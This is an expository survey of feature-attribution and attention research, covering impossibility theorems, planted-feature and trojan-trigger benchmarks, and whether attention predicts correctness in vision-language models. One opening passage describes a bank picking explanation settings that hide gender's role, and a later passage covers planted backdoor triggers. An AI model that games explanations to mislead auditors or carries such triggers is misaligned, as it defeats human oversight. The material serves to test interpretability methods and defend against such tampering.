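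A bank in a dispute has a reason to prefer some explanations to others, and it may be able to get one it prefers without manipulating anything. Bordt and colleagues trained two standard kinds of model on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP, a method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of features, could give a different explanation of the same prediction for each model. The explanations also varied with the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. A bank could choose whichever defensible combination made gender look least important, and an outsider would struggle to prove that choice wrong.

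If the bank's map doesn't highlight gender, that is therefore weak evidence that gender played no part, because an unfair bank could supply the same map as a fair one. A map that highlights gender is stronger evidence that it did play a part, since the bank had good reason not to produce one. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible, because it is unclear whether a single model could fool them all. This helps only if the examiner runs the methods instead of the bank.

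An examiner with enough access can also query the model directly, for example by submitting applications that differ only in gender. Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner should do this and ignore the supplied explanations. They concede that researchers still need to establish which legally relevant properties such queries can reveal. The examiner also has to choose the right inputs, and a map the examiner has made independently may suggest which ones to try.

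## Whether attribution scores predict what the model will do

Even with an honestly made map and full access to the model, an examiner still has to decide what the scores are good for. If a high score means that a feature mattered, then changing that feature should change the output. People may want to use the scores to predict what the model would do with an input it hasn't received. For example, a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

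### The same score for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can't answer such questions in general. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at a baseline. For SHAP, the baseline output is the average output over the training data. A method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

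With one feature, completeness alone determines the score, so only the function's values at the input and the baseline matter. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, and compare four invented functions:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| x up to x = 1, then flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
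| 1 − x/2 up to x = 1, then x/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |

The first three functions have the same score, but a small increase in x raises the output of the first, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The first and last functions are identical from x = 1 upwards, yet their scores are 1 and 0. So raising a feature with a positive score won't necessarily raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero can still affect it.

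Bilodeau and colleagues framed the general case as a test between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an input, for example that raising income raises the output and that raising income lowers it. The user sees only the scores and has to choose. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for turning scores into a choice,

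specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

For any behaviour near the input and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both. Linearity extends the one-feature example to models with many features, because a feature must get the same score as in the one-feature model when it is the only one that affects the output. The theorem also requires a baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models, such as neural networks with ReLUs, flexible enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces.

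### What the theorem leaves open

A worst-case guarantee has to hold even for peculiar models that training might never produce, so we can't infer from the theorem how often scores are misleading in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. They proved that for very simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases under a mild condition on the baseline.

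They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features that the output was sensitive to. Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, so an attribution map could fail this test and still pick out a region the size of a watermark.

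Plain gradients fall outside the theorem. For a small enough change they always give the right answer, because a gradient is the slope at the input. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some but not all of the tabular datasets, and no better than guessing on the images. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly.

The theorem also leaves untouched the option of running the model again with a changed input. Suppose a user wants to know whether any change to a feature of up to δ could move the output by at least ε, and the output can never change more than L times as fast as the feature. The user tries n random values and concludes that the model is sensitive if the output ever moves. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with a probability of at least

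1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for a small classifier, but a photograph contains far more than ten pixels, so the user needs some idea of where to look before starting.

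### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

People often use attribution scores to rank features, and then treat the ranking as a fact about the data or about a type of model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a limit on such rankings when features are collinear, meaning that they are correlated and carry much of the same information. They wanted a ranking to have three properties:

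- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. (This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense.)

No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income. Training with one random seed produces a model in which income gets the higher attribution score, and training with another produces a model in which the ratio does. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

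Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in Lean 4, a language for formal mathematics. The impossibility result assumes only that training can produce models that rank features in opposite orders, but their estimates of how severe the problem is for particular types of model rest on further assumptions. Retraining changed the rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. For two collinear features in a breast cancer dataset, the order reversed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

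The scores may still describe each individual model correctly. The lender's ranking may be right for the model it uses today and wrong for next month's replacement, even though both were trained on the same data. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable, which gives up completeness.

### Planted features

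Theorems can't show how well an attribution map works on a real network, and on ordinary data nobody knows which features the network uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by altering datasets so that a network had to use a feature they had added.

They collected photographs of birds, 1,200 per species, and paired species that are easy to confuse. They then assigned the two labels at random, so that nothing about the birds could predict them. Finally they altered every photograph with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region, and left the others alone. A network that does well on these pictures must be using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, and for those the researchers measured

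share = total score inside the altered region / total score in the whole image

The altered region's share of the total attribution score, ignoring plus and minus signs, should be close to 100% however small the region is. None of the five methods tested, which included plain gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, it contained 69% of SHAP's total score on average, compared with the 40% expected from random scores.

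The maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence, even though a missing watermark was just as good a reason for the other label. The network's reliance on the alteration must also have grown as its accuracy improved during training, but for most methods the share rose little or erratically.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights in a recurrent network. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used these words. These words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention. The mixing between neighbouring words that Tutek and Šnajder described may partly explain the weights, but that wouldn't help someone using them to find the shortcut.

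Rationale models did much better. In these models, one part selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, so the selection must include some of what the prediction depends on. Nearly all of them picked out the decisive words almost perfectly. In a harder version, where half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, they also selected some of those articles, so a selection can include words that the classifier ignores.

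Casper and colleagues (2023) planted trojan triggers, which are patterns that make a network give a label chosen by whoever tampered with its training. They scored 16 attribution methods by the average per-pixel difference between each method's map and the trigger's true position. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank map. Occlusion, which dates from 2013, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

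The blank map is harder to beat than it seems. Suppose a trigger covers 5% of an image. A blank map is wrong only there, so its average error is 0.05. A map that gives the trigger a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0.06 does worse, with an error of 0.057, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. The benchmark therefore shows that most maps put a lot of their score in the wrong places, but it doesn't show that people would have failed to find the triggers with them.

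In both of these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. In 2022, Adebayo, who had led the work on sanity checks, and other colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a planted shortcut to a user who doesn't know what it is. They found the methods ineffective, especially when the shortcut was something like a blurred background rather than a visible mark. Attribution maps could also suggest that a model relied on a shortcut when it didn't. The copyright notice on the horse photographs was an easier case because it was a visible mark.

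### Highlighted features that count against the answer

A feature can matter because it made the answer less likely, but people who see a bright region on a map usually take it as a reason for the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often that interpretation is wrong. For each input, they removed the feature whose score had the largest absolute value. If the score was positive, removing the feature should have lowered the model's confidence in its answer, so they counted a violation when confidence rose. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature, because any one of them might create an unnatural input.

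They tested nine methods on nine datasets, and every method had violations. Raw attention was among the worst. The table shows how often it failed on three of the datasets, and what happened when they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient or by part of that gradient.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
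| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In visual question answering, removing the image region with the most attention made the model more confident in 40% of cases. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a feature as counting against an answer. Even if a weight is meant to show only that a region mattered, a display that presents the region as the basis for the answer is wrong in those cases.

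The missing sign is only part of the problem. Multiplying by the size of the gradient also leaves every score positive, yet it reduced violations on all three datasets, so it must have changed which feature ranked highest. The full product, a weight times its gradient, works best because it estimates how much the output would change if the weight fell to zero, which is close to what the test measures.

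That estimate is less reliable in deeper networks. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common for almost all methods as they added layers. For the product of weight and gradient, the violation rate was 14 percentage points higher in transformers than in simpler attention models. The rate for Integrated Gradients ranged from 4% on one model that answers questions about images to 23% on a text classifier. They also found that scores on existing measures of faithfulness hardly differed between explanations with many violations and those with few, partly because averaging over many features hides an error in the top one.

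### Scores trained on ablations

A method can be trained to predict the effect of removing a piece of text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from the observation that some attention heads are more useful than others. When a model answered a question about field goals in an American football game, one head attended to the distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. Averaging all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest.

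Their method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a piece of text as

score = Σₕ θₕ × attention from head h to that piece

To learn the coefficients, the researchers hid from the model about half of the text, chosen at random, by blocking all attention to it, and measured how much less likely the model's original response became. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the results.

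Training therefore takes about 64,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text). After that, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as one forward pass. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass, which took more than eight times as long as AT2. Fitting a separate predictor to each response takes at least 32 forward passes to reach similar accuracy.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples with three language models of up to 8 billion parameters. AT2 predicted the effects of ablations about as well as predictors that used many ablations to fit each response separately, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, whose average attention predicted the effects poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. In one test, removing the lowest-scoring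 passages improved the model's answers to questions that came with many irrelevant passages.

This partly settles the dispute about attention weights. The weights contain enough information to predict what the model will do when part of the text is removed, but a researcher can't tell which attention heads hold that information without first intervening on the model.

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to vision-language models. They divided each image into regions, such as objects and blocks of text, and trained one coefficient per head to predict how hiding a region would affect what the model wrote. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five types of task. The correlation measures how closely the predicted order of effects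 matches the order they found by ablation.

| Method | Rank correlation | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Plain gradient | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 1.90 |
| Relevance propagation adapted to attention | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Learned from ablations | 0.72 | 0.024 |

The learned scores were about as accurate as the best older methods and roughly a hundred times faster, which is fast enough to follow a model while it is still writing. However, the correlations are inflated, because random scores should have a correlation of about zero and here have 0.31. This may be because larger regions receive higher total scores and also matter more. Average attention is only slightly better than random scores.

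The coefficients also depend on the training material. When Kang and colleagues trained them on one type of task and tested them on another, the correlation fell to between 0.53 and 0.65. Training on a mixture restored it. They trained the coefficients only on cases where the model answered correctly. When the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer, the predictions became less accurate about a fifth of the way through. The scores are therefore less reliable in the cases that someone looking for errors would want to examine.

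### Scores for parts of the model

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) applies similar training to a model's components instead of its input. The method ranks components such as attention heads by how much a behaviour depends on them. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves the k highest-scoring components mostly unchanged, and shifts the rest towards the values they have on a different input. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible. Because k keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for both small and large selections, and each larger selection contains the smaller ones.

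Arora and colleagues point out that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here. The method learns an order, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change that order, so the scores don't have to add up to any particular total. It is also the kind of method Bilodeau and colleagues had called for, since it optimises directly for a task the user defines.

On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. Keeping the whole model gives 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components produce a far stronger preference for the right answer than the whole model does, presumably because the selection leaves out components that reduce it, like the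 negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Arora and colleagues recognise this flaw and proposed a second measure that rewards small selections that still give the right answer. On that measure, their method was either ahead of Integrated Gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

The method used about a fiftieth of the compute of the most similar alternatives, which need separate training for each size of selection. But it learns one ranking for a whole task, so it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer to a particular input.

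### What the training leaves out

AT2 and its visual counterpart predict the effect of removing several things by adding up their scores. This fails when one thing can substitute for another. Suppose a text states a fact twice, and the model answers correctly (1) if it can see either sentence and incorrectly (0) if it can see neither. The additive scores that best fit all four combinations of hidden and visible sentences give each sentence 0.5. They therefore predict a drop of 0.5 from hiding one sentence, but the real drop is 0. Zhou and colleagues note that simpler tests, which remove features one at a time, make the opposite mistake and score the first sentence removed as useless.

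The scores also predict only the effects of the kind of change used in training. In the football example, a high score for the sentence about a 21-yard field goal predicts that the model would be less likely to answer "21 yards" if that sentence were hidden from it. It doesn't predict what the model would answer if someone changed the distance to 30 yards. A model that picks the smallest number would then answer "25 yards", the length of the field goal mentioned beside it, and a model that copies whichever distance follows a certain phrase would answer "30 yards". Both models could have produced the same scores on the original text.

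## Whether looking at the right place goes with the right answer

At best, attribution scores predict how a model's output will change when its input changes, but many people who look at an attention map want to know whether the answer is right. A map that is bright on the relevant part of a picture seems like a reason to trust the answer. Researchers have tested this by training models to attend to the places people look at, and by comparing attention maps for right and wrong answers.

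### Training models to look where people look

Models for visual question answering often used to answer from the question alone. When asked what colour some bananas were, they would answer "yellow" even if the bananas were green, because "yellow" was usually correct in training. A test called VQA-CP exposes this problem by using different answer frequencies in the training and test data. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to "What sport ...?" in training, and "volleyball" in the test.

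Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to break the habit with the human maps that Das and colleagues had collected, which covered about 6% of the data. Their base model received each picture as a list of regions found by an object detector. They gave every region a human score:

human score = average inside / (average inside + average outside)

The averages are of the human map's values inside and outside the region, so a region twice as bright as the rest of the picture scores 0.67. The model's own score for region r, written αᵣ, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region, added up. Their method, HINT, looks for pairs of regions that the person and the model rank in opposite orders, and penalizes the model for each one:

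loss = Σ |αᵣ′ − αᵣ| over misranked pairs + λ × loss for wrong answers

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking penalty to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients. This didn't reduce the model's reliance on answer frequencies, because the later layers could still produce an answer without using the information attention had selected. Applying the penalty to gradients is meant to prevent this, since they measure how much a region affects the final answer. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 7 percentage points to 46.73%.

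Wu and Mooney published a related method, self-critical reasoning, in the same year. As Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) describe it in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, it only needs regions to be labeled important or unimportant. It penalizes the model if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more. Its published score on VQA-CP was 49.5%.

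### The same gains from meaningless regions

Shrestha and colleagues repeated both experiments with guidance that should have been useless. In one version they reversed the human scores, so training rewarded the model for relying on regions people had ignored. In another they gave each region a fixed random score, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy with HINT. The last column is for models trained and tested on VQAv2, the original collection, where the answer frequencies don't shift between training and testing.

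| Guidance | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | VQAv2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Reversed human maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random scores, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random scores, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |

All four kinds of guidance produced almost the same gain on the VQA-CP test. For self-critical reasoning, too, test accuracy was 49.1% or 49.2% whatever the guidance, and no difference between kinds of guidance was statistically significant.

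Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The penalties lowered accuracy on the training questions by 8 to 14 points. A model that associates bananas less strongly with yellow does better when answer frequencies differ between the training and test data, and worse when they don't, as the last column shows.

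They tested this explanation with a penalty that doesn't involve regions. Alongside normal training, the penalty pushed the model's score for every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the data was enough to reach 48.9% on VQA-CP.

Models trained with human maps used relevant regions more often than models trained with useless guidance. But for 70% of the HINT model's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones. The higher score on VQA-CP was therefore not evidence that the model had learned to look in the right place.

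### Whether the right place contained the answer

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that these experiments had never tested the methods fairly. The models depended on an object detector, which often missed objects or misidentified them. If the question is what animal is in the picture, and the detector has described the cow as something else, a model trained to rely on that region learns nothing about cows, even though the region is in the right place.

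They measured the problem on GQA, a set of questions generated from detailed annotations of photographs. Only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. The usual method, which chooses relevant regions by position alone, selected an average of 5.4 regions per question, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match.

Reich and Schultz then inserted the missing information into the training data and marked only regions with the right content as relevant. They also reported separate results for test questions where the detector had found the necessary information. The table shows how many percentage points each method added on questions with shifted answer frequencies, compared with training on the same data without guidance. Attention alignment trains the attention weights to match the human scores, and VisFIS combines several training objectives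 of this kind.

| Method | Usual training, all test questions | Corrected training, questions with complete information |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +6.3 |
| Attention alignment | −0.9 | +3.6 |
| Self-critical reasoning | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +1.6 |

Regularization doesn't easily explain the gains in the second column. If the models had only forgotten the usual answers, they should have done worse on questions whose answer frequencies were the same in training and testing, but accuracy on such questions with complete information rose by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Regions chosen by content also helped more than regions chosen by position for all four methods. But the gains were below 2 points for HINT and self-critical reasoning, and the corrected training needs annotations that most collections lack. Shrestha and colleagues' explanation of the original gains on VQA-CP still stands.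 The reply adds that relying on the right region can help when the region contains usable information.

In a second paper from the same year, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz separate grounding, which means relying on the relevant parts of the picture, from reasoning about what is there. Without shortcuts, a correct answer requires both. A model can therefore rely on the right objects and still answer incorrectly, while a correct answer without good grounding indicates a shortcut. They counted each combination for the base model that HINT had used, on GQA questions with shifted answer frequencies:

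| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the relevant objects | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Did not rely on them | 29.7% | 46.9% |

The model gave two-thirds of its correct answers without relying on the relevant objects, so even a test designed to defeat shortcuts does not force a model to use them. Still, the model was right more often when it relied on the relevant objects (64% of the time) than when it didn't (39%), a correlation of about 0.21 between grounding and correctness.

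### Attention to the evidence behind wrong answers

More recent studies examine a similar question in vision-language models, mostly with attention weights. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pictures on which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. The model divides a picture into patches, and the researchers counted a patch as evidence if it overlapped a box. For each layer, they averaged the attention of all heads and calculated AUROC, which here is the probability that a random evidence patch receives more attention than a random other patch. A layer whose attention was unrelated to the evidence would score about 50%.

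| Model | First half of the layers | Second half | Layers chosen by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.4% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 51.3% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.5% | 65.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 55.4% | 68.1% | 81.2% |

The last column uses the 10% of layers that scored highest on a small annotated sample. About 100 examples were enough to identify them.

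The researchers then separated right answers from wrong ones. In both groups, the deeper layers gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the picture. In one example, the model attended to the right part of the picture but wrongly connected the words "logitech" and "nano receiver", probably because they often appear together in its training text.

The paper's title calls this seeing without believing, but the attention weights show only that the model attended to the right patches. It could still have misread a digit in a printed price.

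Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could use this attention to correct the answers. They smoothed the attention from the chosen layers into a mask e, darkened the parts of the picture with little attention, and asked the question again:

new brightness = (0.5 + 0.5 × e) × old brightness

A part of the image with no attention keeps half its brightness, and a part where e is 1 doesn't change. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models, and by 11.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. Telling the models in words to attend to the visual evidence changed their scores by less than one point.

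The four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models received pictures highlighted using Qwen2.5-VL's attention, because extracting their own attention caused memory problems. The 11.1-point gain therefore shows that one model's attention can help another, but not that LLaVA-NeXT had found the evidence itself. The four Qwen and Gemma models used attention from their own families and gained 5.5 points on average.

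For those four models, highlighting removed roughly a tenth to a fifth of the errors. So some errors could be corrected using information about location that the model already had. Most errors remained, and these could have come from misreading the evidence or from what the model did with it afterwards. All four tasks involved finding and reading text in documents, receipts and scenes, where the evidence is usually in one small area.

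### Concentrated attention and correct answers

Even if models attend to the relevant evidence for many wrong answers, their attention could still be stronger or more concentrated for right ones. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether concentrated attention predicts correctness in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Their 3,090 samples consisted of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, 1,000 counting questions, 1,000 questions about spatial relations and 90 open-ended questions.

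Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, define the measures in more detail. This paper comes from largely the same team and reports the same results, so it isn't independent confirmation. The researchers averaged attention over heads and over the words of the answer, which gave each patch s a share mₛ. One measure was the entropy of these shares:

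H = −Σₛ mₛ log mₛ

The entropy H is zero if one patch gets all the attention and highest if every patch gets the same amount. The other measure is the number of separate clusters formed by the most attended patches. The number of clusters had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036), and entropy had a correlation of −0.012.

Neither measure records where the attention was, so a tight cluster on the wrong object counts the same as one on the right object. One photograph shows a dog in a red collar on a surfboard. PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight focus, which the researchers place on the dog, but the model answered "No" when asked whether the dog had a collar. Another picture shows three baseball players, and the attention formed three clusters, but the model answered "Four" with 92% confidence. The best pattern of attention also depends on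 the question. For example, a model asked whether it is a rainy day may do best to spread its attention over the whole scene. Pooling different types of question could therefore hide a relationship that exists within one type.

### How a look can be necessary and uninformative

Mann and colleagues also covered the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Covering any 30% of a picture might lower accuracy somewhat, so these particular patches may account for only part of the drop. The models still evidently used information from them, even though the clustering of attention did not predict whether the answer would be right.

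These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Covering patches shows how the model's answer to the same question changes when information is removed, while the correlation is measured across different questions with the information always available. If a model attends to the right object almost every time, its attention can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, even if it needs the object to answer correctly.

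A formula makes this precise. Let p be the share of questions on which the model looks at the right place, and c its overall accuracy. The correlation between looking there and being correct is

r = (accuracy when it looks there − accuracy when it doesn't) × √(p(1 − p) / (c(1 − c)))

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it looks at the right place and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it looks there on half the questions, r is 0.50. If it looks there on 98% of them, r is only 0.15, although the two accuracy rates haven't changed.

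The formula explains how a near-zero correlation is possible, but it may not be the main reason for this one, since the clustering measures don't record whether the model looked at the right place. Mann and colleagues got a better result by training a small network to predict whether an answer was correct from the attention on every patch in all 32 layers of one model. The network gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 72.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. So the complete maps contained information about correctness that a person couldn't read from how concentrated the attention looked.

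Other signals were more informative. When a model was asked the same question ten times, the agreement among its answers had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness. A classifier using the model's internal values at a single layer was better still at recognising wrong answers about whether an object was present. For LLaVA-1.5, it scored 95.6%, compared with 72.5% for the complete maps on the same scale.

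### Why another benchmark found a correlation

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) found that a model was more likely to answer correctly when it paid more attention to the correct option. Their benchmark has eight kinds of visual puzzle based on intelligence tests, such as rotating a shape or predicting how folded paper will look. The answer options are drawn inside the picture, so the researchers could measure the average share of attention on the correct option while the model wrote its reasoning. Across 200 puzzles, this share had a correlation of 0.34 with correctness, which rose to 0.41 after they corrected for image patches that attract attention regardless of content.

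The table compares this result with the earlier ones.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Type of question | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann and colleagues | Number of attention clusters | Mostly objects, counting and spatial relations | 0.001 |
| Mann and colleagues | Entropy of attention | Mostly objects, counting and spatial relations | −0.012 |
| Reich and Schultz | Reliance on the relevant objects | Questions with shifted answer frequencies | 0.21, calculated from their percentages |
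| Sinha and colleagues | Share of attention on the correct option | Multiple-choice visual puzzles | 0.34 |

The studies differ most in what they measured. Sinha and colleagues measured how much attention fell on a particular place, while Mann and colleagues measured the shape of the attention, regardless of where it fell.

The puzzles also favour a correlation because each possible answer has its own place in the picture, so attending to the correct option is close to choosing it. In the question about the dog's collar, "Yes" and "No" depend on the same few patches, so attention to those patches can't favour either answer. The models may have mattered too, since Sinha and colleagues' benchmark included newer ones, such as Qwen2.5-VL. They also used attention from the last layer during the reasoning, while Mann and colleagues used attention during the answer.

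In the puzzle result, the model attended clearly more to the option it chose only when that option was correct. On right answers, the correct option received a share of 0.24 and the others 0.16. On wrong answers, the chosen option received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17, a difference small enough to be chance. If the model attended to an option only because it had already chosen it and was writing about it, the chosen option should have received more attention on wrong answers too. Attention may instead settle on one option when the model has found a good reason for it, and stay spread out when the model is guessing.

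The paper's figures don't fit together perfectly. The model answered 87 of the 200 puzzles correctly, or 43.5%, far below the 80% that people averaged on the benchmark. If attention to the correct option correlates positively with accuracy, the model should score above 43.5% on the quarter of puzzles where that option received the most attention, but Sinha and colleagues report 35.7%. The exact size of the correlation is therefore uncertain, although a positive relationship is plausible for this kind of task.

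### A fourth stripe on the logo

When a model counts parts of a familiar object, its right and wrong answers can come from looking at the same part of the image. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and a fifth leg to other animals. They also altered flags, chessboards and other familiar images. They asked five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the stripes or legs.

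The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered pictures, and only 2.12% on the altered animals. About three-quarters of their answers matched the familiar version, such as "three" for a logo altered to have four stripes. A heat map centred on the logo would look equally reassuring whether the model answered "three" or "four".

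Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the parts of vision-language models that process the picture before the language model receives it. The classifier counted the legs with 95.26% accuracy. The encoders' output therefore contained the information, and something later in the model failed to use it. Outsiders can't access this output in commercial models, so the result must come from other models and may not apply to the five that failed.

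In the other experiment, the researchers removed the background, for example by keeping only the logo from a photograph. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the familiar version fell from 75.70% to 35.12%, so the background had evidently encouraged the familiar answer. But the models still got most answers wrong with little else to look at, so directing them to the right place would not have been enough. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

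### When the text contradicts the picture

Attention should be more informative when the competing answers come from different parts of the input. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested this by giving models a picture, a question and a short document. In the conflict condition, the document named a similar but wrong answer, such as a different colour from the one in the picture. They used 2,000 questions and four open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

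The four models were right 92.5% to 94.2% of the time when given a correct document. When the document was false, they replaced 34.8% to 71.4% of those correct answers with the document's claim. Some of the replaced answers may never have depended on the picture, because the correct document also contained them.

For each question, the researchers measured how much of the attention at the end of the prompt went to the picture, as a share of the attention to the picture and the text after it. In three of the four models, this share was slightly higher when the document was false than when it was correct, by 0.01 to 0.04 in the last third of the layers. These models still often repeated the false text.

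Differences between questions were more informative. The last column gives the probability that the model attended less to the picture for a randomly chosen answer that followed the text than for a randomly chosen answer that didn't.

| Model | Correct answers dropped for the false text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 34.8% | 69% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 47.9% | 77% |
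| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion | 62.3% | 71% |
| LLaVA-Interleave, 0.5 billion | 71.4% | 77% |

Attention to the picture therefore helps predict which source a model will follow, but the prediction is often wrong. Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion from this, because they didn't change the attention to see whether the answer would change.

A model's answer may also match the document because the model tends to give that answer whichever source supports it. The researchers paired questions so that one picture showed A with a document claiming B, and the other showed B with a document claiming A. In 28% to 41% of pairs, a model gave the same answer both times. LLaVA-1.6 did this as often as it followed the document on both questions. Asking only one question from each pair would have made many of these answers look like reliance on the document.

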